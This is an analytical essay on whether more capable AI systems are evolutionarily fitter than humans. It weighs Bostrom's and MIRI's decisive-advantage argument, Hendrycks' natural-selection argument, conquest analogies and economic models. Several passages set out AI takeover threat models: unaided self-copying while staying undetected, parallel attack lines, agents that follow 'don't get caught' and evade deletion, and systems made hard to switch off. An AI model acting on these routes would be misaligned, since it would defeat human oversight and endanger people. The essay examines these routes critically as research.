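# Whether more capable AI systems are evolutionarily fitter than humans

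## What capability and fitness mean, and which comparison is at issue

Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence rest on the assumption, drawn from evolutionary biology, that a more capable system will outlast and outcompete a less capable one. If that is true, AI systems that surpass people at most tasks should eventually take over the resources and roles that people now hold. A system or population that does so is an AI successor, whether or not humans survive the change. The assumption links capability to fitness, but the two are defined separately and need not rise together.

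Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many tasks, as measured by tests or real work. Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants something leaves in a given environment. It does not mean strength, worth or intelligence, although the phrase "survival of the fittest" suggests all three.

Chimpanzees make tools, remember where fruit ripens and form alliances, while the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* does none of these things. Yet a female chimpanzee bears about one infant every five years, and *E. coli* in fresh broth can multiply a hundredfold in a day. In one laboratory experiment, biologists have moved 1% of each bacterial population into new broth every day for more than thirty years. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, reports that the bacteria had gone through 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work. Chimpanzees would need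 close to two million years to go through that many generations.

This does not make the bacterium fitter in every sense. A chimpanzee in a flask of broth would leave no descendants, but in any population of constant size, each individual leaves on average one surviving offspring. Bacteria in a stable gut and chimpanzees in a stable forest therefore have the same fitness per generation, one, despite their enormous difference in capability.

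The word "expected" in the definition separates fitness from actual reproductive success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes the common view among philosophers of biology that fitness is a propensity, so an organism can be disposed to leave many offspring and, by bad luck, leave none. Without some such distinction, "the fittest leave the most descendants" is true by definition and explains nothing. Similarly, it is close to a tautology that the AI systems that spread best will become common, but the claim that the most capable systems will spread best is factual and could be false.

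Averages can also mislead. Suppose one organism leaves two offspring every year, and another leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two, but over two years the steady line multiplies by four and the fluctuating line by three. A single year with no survivors ends a lineage, however good its other years were. In AI, a lineage is a line of systems in which each comes from an earlier one by copying, retraining or design. A shared shock is a failure that hits all or most members of a lineage at once because they share hardware, suppliers or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model). *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds its model of AI evolution around such failures.

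### Relative and absolute fitness

Relative fitness is growth compared with rivals, and it determines whose share of a population rises. Absolute fitness is growth in a population's own numbers, and it determines whether the population persists. Kokko shows how little can be inferred about absolute fitness from relative fitness. Suppose there are a million bacteria of an ancestral strain and a million of an evolved strain whose fitness is 70% higher. The ancestral strain might double to 2 million while the evolved strain reaches 3.4 million. It might stay at 1 million while the evolved strain reaches 1.7 million, or fall to about 741,000 while the evolved strain rises to about 1.26 million. In every case the evolved strain's share rises from 50% to 63%, so an observer who knew only the shares could not tell whether the ancestral strain was growing or declining.

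Both lineages can shrink. For example, two AI lineages, A and B, might each start with 1,024 running copies, with A keeping half of its copies in every generation and B keeping a quarter.

| Generation | Copies of A | Copies of B | A's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% | 2,048 |
| 1 | 512 | 256 | 67% | 768 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 80% | 320 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 97% | 33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

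By the tenth generation, the whole population is a single copy of A. Conservation biologists face the same problem with real species. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, a study of a method for predicting how well populations match a changing environment, warns that a genotype can spread because it does better than another even while the populations that contain it decline.

Standard models can hide a population's decline. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) explains that much of population genetics uses relative fitness and fixes the population's size from outside the model. The population in such a model never shrinks, however low fitness falls. The paper adds that relative fitness does not allow comparison across populations. This is a problem for the claim that AI systems are "fitter than humans", because the two are not variants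 within one population.

The two measures diverged in the long bacterial experiment. Kokko notes that evolved strains generally outnumber their ancestors when both grow in one flask, but yield fewer cells than the ancestors when each grows alone. This lower yield is partly because the evolved cells are larger.

### What natural selection requires, and what could reproduce

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of when natural selection occurs. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, names three conditions:

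- Variation: individuals in a population differ.
- Differences in reproduction: those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble one another in the relevant respect.

The list does not include genes. Lewontin says explicitly that cultural inheritance would suffice and that resources need not be scarce. For example, two bacterial strains with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes, is not specific to biology either. The 1970 wording requires fitness itself to be heritable, which is stricter than necessary. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that if tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height stops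 affecting fitness after that.

According to Godfrey-Smith, variation need not be random, so the theory can still apply to AI systems that are deliberately engineered. He also sees no fundamental difference between natural and artificial selection in the theory, so human choice does not rule it out either. The conditions can therefore hold both in a breeder scenario, where humans choose which systems to copy, and in an ecosystem scenario, where systems are copied without human choice.

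The speed of reproduction matters too. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both split in two, one every day and the other every second day. Individuals of both types have the same number of offspring, but the faster type grows by a factor of 2 per day and the slower by about 1.41. For AI, the length of a generation depends on what we take to be reproducing. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), treats each cycle of improving a model or agent as a generation, but generations would be far shorter if copying a file counted as reproduction.

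The narrowest candidate for the reproducing unit is a set of weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the whole trained model, frozen at release, as the counterpart of an organism, and training as its development. Evolution happens in the wider population of models, which people copy, modify, keep or abandon. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same distinction, and compares the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine whether an organism survives. A broader candidate is the model family, a series of successive models that share an architecture, data or a training recipe. A family can outlast any particular set of weights.

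An agent is a model running with instructions, tools and memory. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) counts active agents rather than machines or calls to a server. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each run an assistant and tend to imitate peers who earn more. The "genotype" they copy is a model paired with an instructed attitude, so an attitude can spread through the population without anyone changing a model's weights.

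A firm might count as well, since it grows or fails as a whole and rivals imitate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with the environment as cohesive wholes and thereby cause some replicators to leave more copies than others. Weights and prompts look like replicators, while running agents and firms look more like interactors.

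The choice of unit can reverse the conclusion about which is fitter. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026, which counts as 10,000 agents but only one firm. When such a job ends, all the agents can disappear without harming the lineage. When a developer replaces a model with its successor, one set of weights drops out of use but the model family continues. Selection at different levels can also favour opposite outcomes. Lewontin reports that in the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle suppresses the normal kind inside the cell, but a fungus with only the mutant kind dies. Similarly, a prompt that spreads quickly among agents could bankrupt the firms that run them.

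### From Butler to three separate questions

The idea that machines might succeed people is almost as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that Butler later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the letter, Butler proposes that usefulness to people has done for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, and he writes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

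Butler thought those successors would still depend on people, who fed and repaired the machines and built new ones. If humans died out, he wrote, the machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals. He therefore expected the machines to treat humans kindly, much as humans treat horses and dogs. The letter nevertheless ends with a call to destroy every machine.

Later writers addressed the missing element, reproduction. J. D. Bernal anticipated self-reproducing machines in 1929, and in the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann sketched how a machine with a description of itself could assemble a copy from spare parts. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, forecast that within fifty to a hundred years organisms designed by humans would reproduce and evolve away from their original form. Their nearest example was the computer virus, which already copied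 itself but evolved mainly through the work of human programmers. They expected this dependence on programmers to weaken as artificial organisms gained control over their own designs. Evolution would then be very fast, because a useful change could pass directly to the next generation. Competition with humans might follow.

These forecasts run together three questions that call for different evidence.

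Whether more capable AI lineages displace less capable ones is a question about relative fitness among AI systems. Relevant evidence includes records of which models people adopt, copy and retire, as well as experiments with competing programs. Even if more capable lineages do displace the others, that implies nothing about whether AI systems displace people. To use one of Butler's examples, watches might drive clocks to extinction without harming the watchmaker.

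When the question is whether AI systems displace humans, there is no common population in which to calculate shares. Any contest would be over land, energy, income and decisions. AI systems could take over most human jobs while the number of humans held steady. Human extinction is a much stronger outcome that requires human absolute fitness to stay below replacement until nobody is left.

Whether an AI population would persist once humans stop supporting it depends on its absolute fitness in an environment without human labour, and so on its autonomy, meaning its ability to maintain, restore and copy itself without human help. Maize lacks this autonomy despite its success under human care. New varieties have repeatedly displaced old ones and the crop covers a vast area, but it scatters its seed so poorly that it would soon die out without farmers. Butler similarly thought that machines would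 gain supremacy over people but be unable to outlive them. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages that cannot restore themselves weaken as the human population declines, which stops them from eliminating humans.

### Why the correlation can change

Even within one of these questions, the strength of the link between capability and fitness depends on the environment. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, networks that classified more accurately had more offspring because the researchers had based fertility on accuracy. If they had rewarded small size instead, accuracy might have had no effect on fitness, or even reduced it. Commercial markets reward accuracy too, but they also reward low prices.

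Any relation between capability and fitness also holds only for a particular range of capability. Suppose that an AI system must complete ten steps to copy itself without help, such as finding a computer, installing the software and staying undetected, and that failure at any step ends the attempt. A system that succeeds at each step half the time completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Raising its success rate per step to 60% brings that to only six in a thousand, but going from 90% to 99% raises overall success from 35% to 90%. Further improvement adds little, and differences in running cost may matter more. A study of weak systems would therefore find almost no relation between capability and unaided copying, while a study of somewhat stronger ones would find a steep relation. With human support, the pattern could be the opposite. Fitness could rise steeply with capability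 among the weakest systems, because users abandon those that cannot do the job, and level off once most systems are good enough.

Competition also changes the competitors' environment. The ancestral bacteria in Kokko's third case could presumably hold their numbers until the evolved strain arrived and took some of their resources. Once that strain has replaced them, it loses its advantage because every remaining competitor has it too. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* describes a conclusion that goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright: selection can lower a population's average fitness when the success of each type depends on how common the types are. By the same logic, if ever more capable AI lineages outcompeted one another, the resulting AI population could be less able to sustain itself than the one it replaced.

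## The argument that greater capability gives a decisive advantage

The most direct argument that capable AI systems would outlast people does not mention reproduction. It treats survival as the result of a contest that the better planner wins. Its central term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) described a decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others combined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, brought the argument to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has three premises and a conclusion:

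1. Capability includes planning, invention and persuasion, and AI systems can become far better than people at all three.
2. Planning, invention and persuasion win resources and remove threats.
3. A large enough gap in these abilities makes up for any initial lack of resources.
4. So the most capable actor ends up controlling what survives.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states much of this argument as a single premise, that a superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on earth, including people, under its control. The claim about physical means needs its own defence, because thinking alone does not give a system control of a factory.

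The conclusion is also about control, which does not guarantee fitness, because an actor that controls what survives could decide to make few copies of itself. MIRI's *The Problem* connects control to fitness by arguing that resources and power help with almost any goal, so an AI system with research to do would build ever more computing clusters to run more instances of itself. But an AI system could also destroy a civilisation without having a decisive strategic advantage, and if it did not survive its own attack, its fitness would be zero.

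### How much room there is above human ability

The argument requires human ability to be well below any ceiling, and MIRI thinks it is. The birth canal limits the size of human brains, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player at the board game Go after three days of training from scratch, without using any human games.

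AI systems can also be copied. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, points out that the hardware used to train a model can afterwards run many instances of it, so the fair comparison is between one person and thousands of experts who share what they learn. Some critics think people succeed through determination or courage more than intelligence. The site replies that developers can optimise those traits too.

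The AI researcher François Chollet thinks of intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so that improving it is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, according to Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable claim about such limits. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance.

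In a chaotic system, measuring the starting conditions much more precisely extends a forecast only a little, however intelligent the forecaster is. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every five days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely makes the forecast useful for five more days, and measuring them a thousand times as precisely adds only fifteen.

This limits prediction, but winning a contest only requires doing better than the other side. A player who wins 51% of independent, equal rounds has about a 74% chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds and about a 98% chance after 10,000. Markets, hacking and scientific research are closer to this model than wars and elections, which do not consist of thousands of equal rounds and can be decided by one early defeat. There is also still room to outperform people in some fields. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses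 even against a perfect player, but in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

Smith thinks that AI could transform production even if Chollet is right. The German company Zeiss uses many small techniques to make mirrors for chip-making machines, and no single employee knows them all. An AI system that recorded such techniques across a whole plant could combine and improve them without being cleverer than the staff. Capability, which here means achieving goals across many tasks, can therefore keep rising after intelligence in Chollet's narrower sense has levelled off.

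### Experiments, money and matter

Invention also requires testing ideas in the world. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds that think a thousand times faster would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. They give the example of a shopper who spends two hours travelling on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from 3 hours to 1.2, making it 2.5 times as fast, and no vehicle could make it more than three times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law from computer science: if a share *p* of a job is done *s* times as fast, the whole job is done 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

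MIRI offers, as a minimum, a picture of AI as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and so do about two hundred years of work every week. Suppose 1% of that work, measured by the time it would take at human speed, consists of experiments that nobody can shorten. The overall speed-up is then about 99 times under Amdahl's law, and a week brings just under two years of progress. That pace would still be overwhelming if it lasted, but it would give everyone else far more time to notice.

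Yudkowsky and Soares reply that thinking can replace or shorten the tests. A fast mind can reinterpret old data, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. They cite Einstein's general relativity, which astronomers confirmed with new observations in 1919. Careful thinkers, they argue, did not need to wait for those observations, because the theory already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

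Mercury is an awkward example, though, because in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained the same anomaly in its orbit by proposing an unseen planet, later named Vulcan. He had correctly predicted Neptune by the same kind of reasoning in 1846. Vulcan fitted the data, but astronomers gave it up after searching for decades. Examples of correct theories therefore can't show how often a good reasoner could safely skip the test. How much the need for tests slows a good reasoner probably varies by field, since a programmer can test code in seconds, but observing a drug's effects after five years takes five years. AI systems also depend on chips, power and repairs that people now supply, which causes similar delays.

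Taken literally, the third premise is false, because greater ability makes up for some disadvantages and not others. MIRI often compares superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, but Stockfish with only a king would lose to a competent player with a king and queen. The premise should therefore specify how large a gap in ability would make up for a poor start.

In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) led an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject. Participants debated how much a team's productivity would have to rise for it to outcompete the rest of the world. A team with a budget of $1 billion might need a 10,000-fold rise, which would bring its output to $10 trillion, or about an eighth of world output at the time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that a thousandfold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. A developer that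 spends $50 billion would need only a 200-fold rise to reach the same $10 trillion.

Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce everyone if it can steal, or if it controls a well-chosen part of the economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than that such a firm would rob the world and get away with it. He took more seriously the possibility that AI research would suddenly become the most important resource, in which case a company could go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. He still considered this unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

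### Defenders and rivals who also have AI

Several AI systems are now close in capability, whereas the argument so far has set one system against people who have none. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, with a Google model close behind. In cybersecurity, the best model with freely downloadable weights scored about as well as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

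Bostrom emphasised that the importance of a six-month lead depends on the speed of progress. If some measure of capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as its pursuer. If AI systems speed up AI research until capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead contains 13 doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. Followers could shorten the lag by copying the leader's methods or using its products. Bostrom therefore expected a single winner if the transition took days or weeks, and several competing powers if it took many years.

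MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many lines of attack at once and would need only one to work. If ten independent attacks each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. But attacks on a defended target are seldom independent, because the first one detected puts the defenders on guard against the rest. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does, though much depends on whether their AI systems are reliable, since systems that shared the attacker's aims would not protect them. According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

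Among rivals of similar strength, resources may matter more than capability. TheZvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that once AI can do most labour, economic power will depend largely on how much an actor can run its models (inference). A slightly weaker model running on ten times as many chips might then spread further than a better one.

An actor with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world, though it is doubtful that it could have. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom thinks an AI system would be less inhibited about using such an advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains that people hesitate to stake everything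 they have on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, while an AI system might not.

An AI system that did accept such bets would survive five in a row about 3% of the time. Its average holdings would stay the same, because the rare winner would have 32 times the original stake, but nearly every lineage that behaved this way would die out. Taking such bets can win a system a decisive strategic advantage once and still make its lineage less likely to persist.

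### What Cortés and Pizarro had besides capability

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so proponents cite historical cases in which a small group overcame a large one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro took 168 men to Cajamarca in Peru and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa. A participant in KatjaGrace's discussion argued that two such victories could not be a fluke. Others answered that disease, hostage-taking and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spaniards.

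The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI system would have such help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one faction and is in charge when the war ends. Kokotajlo later developed the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020).

Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall names disease, divisions among the Indigenous peoples and steel weapons as the main causes, and judges that the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing.

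Smallpox reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in the autumn of 1520, after its people had driven out Cortés and inflicted heavy losses on his forces. It killed a large part of the population, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac, who died within about three months of his accession. It weakened both sides, since it also killed many of Cortés's allies, though it spared most of the Spaniards. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro's expedition arrived. Whatever the cause, his death led to a civil war between his sons Huáscar and Atahualpa, which had just ended when the Spaniards reached Cajamarca.

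Allies supplied most of the soldiers. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had roughly 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous troops, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Ross Hassig's *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* explains that Spanish weapons and horses could break an enemy line, but only large allied forces could exploit the gap. Pizarro's men also gained support from Huáscar's faction and from peoples the Incas had conquered.

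Technology mattered most in close combat. Guns were few and slow to load, so Restall gives more importance to the steel sword. At Cajamarca, horsemen and swordsmen killed thousands of Atahualpa's followers in an afternoon without losing a man. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), gives technology a larger role than Restall does, and includes the ships that kept bringing men, horses and supplies. The participant who said Cortés won without reinforcement was wrong. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest Cortés, who defeated him and took over most of his men.

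Narváez's later career also qualifies the claim about flukes. In 1528 he landed in Florida with about 300 men, who had the same steel and came from the same society. Four members of the expedition reached Mexico eight years later, and Narváez was not one of them. Failures like this are less well remembered than the successes. Even in Peru, the conquest was slower than the capture of Atahualpa suggests. An Inca army besieged Cuzco in 1536, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

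The conquests support part of the argument. A small group with better weapons, experience of other wars and an understanding of its enemies' divisions can take over a state thousands of times its size, and it need not bring the resources with it. But the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs or Incas, so the cases provide little evidence about what a gap in general ability would do. The diseases that helped the Spaniards also have no obvious equivalent unless an AI system makes one. The most transferable lesson is that allies can have good reasons to help a newcomer and still end up under its rule, as the Tlaxcalans did after helping Cortés.

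### Losing influence without a contest

People might also hand over control without any attack or conspiracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose the leverage that came with them.

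No single step has to look like a mistake. A firm that replaces its analysts with AI cuts its costs, and a rival that refuses to do so loses business. As wages shrink, the government comes to rely on taxing AI companies, which gives it more reason to please those companies than to please its citizens. The companies use their influence to loosen the rules on AI, and this speeds up the replacement of more workers. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that any AI system seeks power or holds a decisive strategic advantage.

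Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, describes a similar process from the developers' side. Bostrom expected an AI system with a fixed final goal to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. Estep argues that present language models have no such goal and only take on their users' temporary goals. Their owners nevertheless do these things for them by guarding the weights against theft, training better versions, and raising money for chips and energy. Estep notes that by May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. People transfer agency to the AI a little at a time because each transfer helps them.

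On this route, people do the selecting, as in the breeder scenario, and capability raises fitness because people want capable systems. They could in principle stop choosing them. Owners keep their legal rights, and voters keep their votes, for as long as courts and armies enforce them. Oil states offer mixed evidence on how long that might be. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have often been less accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. It is hard to say whether AI would resemble Norway's oil, because AI, unlike oil, could also staff the police.

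### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that AI would push people out of production. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. Econlib, an economics site, applies this to AI, arguing that people keep a role in production because they are short of time while AI is short of computing power.

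The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI worker can produce 100 designs or 20 letters in an hour, and a person can produce 1 design or 2 letters. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five designs for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only half a design, so the person should write letters. If anyone can start another AI worker by paying its hourly running cost, competition pushes prices down to that cost. If an AI hour costs $100, a design sells for $1 and a letter for $5, so a person who writes two letters an hour earns $10. Suppose food and housing cost that person $32 a day.

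| Cost of one AI hour | Price of a design | Price of a letter | Person's pay for 8 hours | Left after living costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $80 | $48 |
| $40 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $32 | $0 |
| $10 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $8 | −$24 |

In every row the person has a job and gains from trade, because an hour of writing letters earns enough to buy ten designs, while an hour of designing produces one. But in the last row the person cannot afford to eat. The hourly wage is always the cost of an AI hour multiplied by 2/20, the ratio of the person's letter output to the AI's, so it falls in proportion to the cost of AI.

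This result assumes that living costs stay at $32. If cheap AI also made food and housing ten times cheaper, the person in the last row would be as well off as in the first. So much depends on the price of things AI cannot easily multiply, such as land and energy, which data centres also need. Noah Smith has used comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs, but *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet?) points out that Smith makes an exception for competition over a scarce resource such as energy. The post also argues that people might not be able to retrain fast enough if the remaining jobs kept changing.

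Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), assumes computers can do all economically valuable work and finds that wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, which is the rule used in the table. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero, although wages need not be low if that computing power stays valuable. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), find that wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks left for people, but that they rise at first and then collapse if automation reaches every task.

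All of these models assume that people and AI systems trade peacefully. MIRI objects that trade ends when one side gains more by overpowering the other. It gives the example of horses, which people did not go on trading with once they had cars, and the surplus horses were turned into glue. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million horses by 1960. Unlike horses, though, people own land and shares. Someone whose wage falls to nothing can live on rent, dividends or a state pension, provided that the law still protects them. Low wages would therefore reduce people's influence well before they threatened the size of the human population.

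### How far present capability turns into results

Both the sudden and the gradual route require AI systems to get things done in the world, and high test scores are weak evidence that they can. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the test, and many benchmarks compare AI with earlier AI rather than with people.

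The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real work. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report, the index consists of 240 projects from professional freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

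In October 2025 the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Better models explain only part of the rise, because CAIS had also improved the software around them, for example by adding a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for correction. Even so, the pass rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, and the failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7%.

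Epoch AI set a higher standard by testing models on its own staff's work. In the October test that Hong, Burnham and Bye describe, the two leading models averaged 65% on the group's grading scheme. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with newer models, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. This gap suggests that benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to competitive strength.

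The share of AI research done by AI matters most for a sudden lead, because automating research could turn a six-month gap into an enormous one. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, the work would finish only 1.35 times as fast. If the share were 90%, it would finish ten times as fast. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and AI judges can overrate AI work. When CAIS tried automated reviewers on the Remote Labor Index, they overstated the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold.

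## The argument that natural selection will favour AI systems over people

The argument from decisive advantage depends on an AI system that can defeat everyone else. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similarly bleak conclusion without one. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects many AI systems whose abilities rise gradually. He thinks competition among the companies and armies that use them will shape these systems more than their designers' intentions do. His argument has four steps:

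1. Companies and armies that hand work to AI agents outcompete those that do not, so agents make more and more decisions with less and less supervision.
2. Agents differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others, so natural selection acts on them.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. People cannot control selfish agents that are more capable than they are, so the agents displace them.

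Capability does the work in steps 1 and 4, while step 3 would apply to agents of any ability.

To illustrate step 1, Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has spent a year writing successful advertisements from detailed instructions. The company finds it more efficient to ask for a whole marketing campaign, and eventually gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that have a person check every decision pay more and move more slowly. The AI spreads because it does good work for the price, and it doesn't have to be selfish for this to happen.

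Step 2 uses a looser form of Lewontin's conditions, in which a new system need only resemble earlier ones. Even a system trained from scratch will resemble them, because engineers reuse architectures, data and training methods. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread to a rival company, although Chrome had no offspring in the ordinary sense.

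Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without any intent. Male lions often kill other males' cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would therefore spread less. He compares an AI agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught". The second has all the first's options and a few more, so it should generally do better. Similarly, an AI that is easy to switch off is less likely to be running next year than one whose removal would disrupt a firm's daily operations.

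Extra options help an agent only if using them does not get it deleted. Suppose cheating agents leave 10% more copies per generation than honest ones, but owners delete every cheating copy they catch. Cheating spreads if owners catch fewer than about 9% of cheating agents in each generation, and dies out if they catch more. A more capable agent may be better at avoiding detection, so selfish rule-breaking could raise its fitness even where the same behaviour would eliminate a less capable agent.

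Hendrycks supports step 4, as MIRI does, by pointing to how fast computers run and how easily AI systems can be copied. People need nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of upbringing to produce a working adult. He concludes that AIs will be "more capable and fit than humans", often vastly so. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, draws the same conclusion from the spread of automation.

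Fast copying directly affects fitness, but fast thinking matters only if it helps a system survive or spread. Hendrycks mentions John Henry, the American folk hero who beat a steam drill and died from the effort. Steam drills replaced workers who used hammers, but the human population kept growing because the drills competed with people for work but not for food.

The argument also relies on a very broad meaning of "selfish". Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems. In this sense, almost any capable and popular system is selfish, so step 3 adds little to step 1. It would add more only if selection favoured agents that lie, hoard resources or resist shutdown, which depends on what their environment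 rewards.

The paper's historical examples show developers giving up some transparency at each stage in return for better performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and language models acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. These examples are good evidence that competition favours capability over ease of inspection, but they do not show that the more selfish programs spread.

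### What people choose to copy

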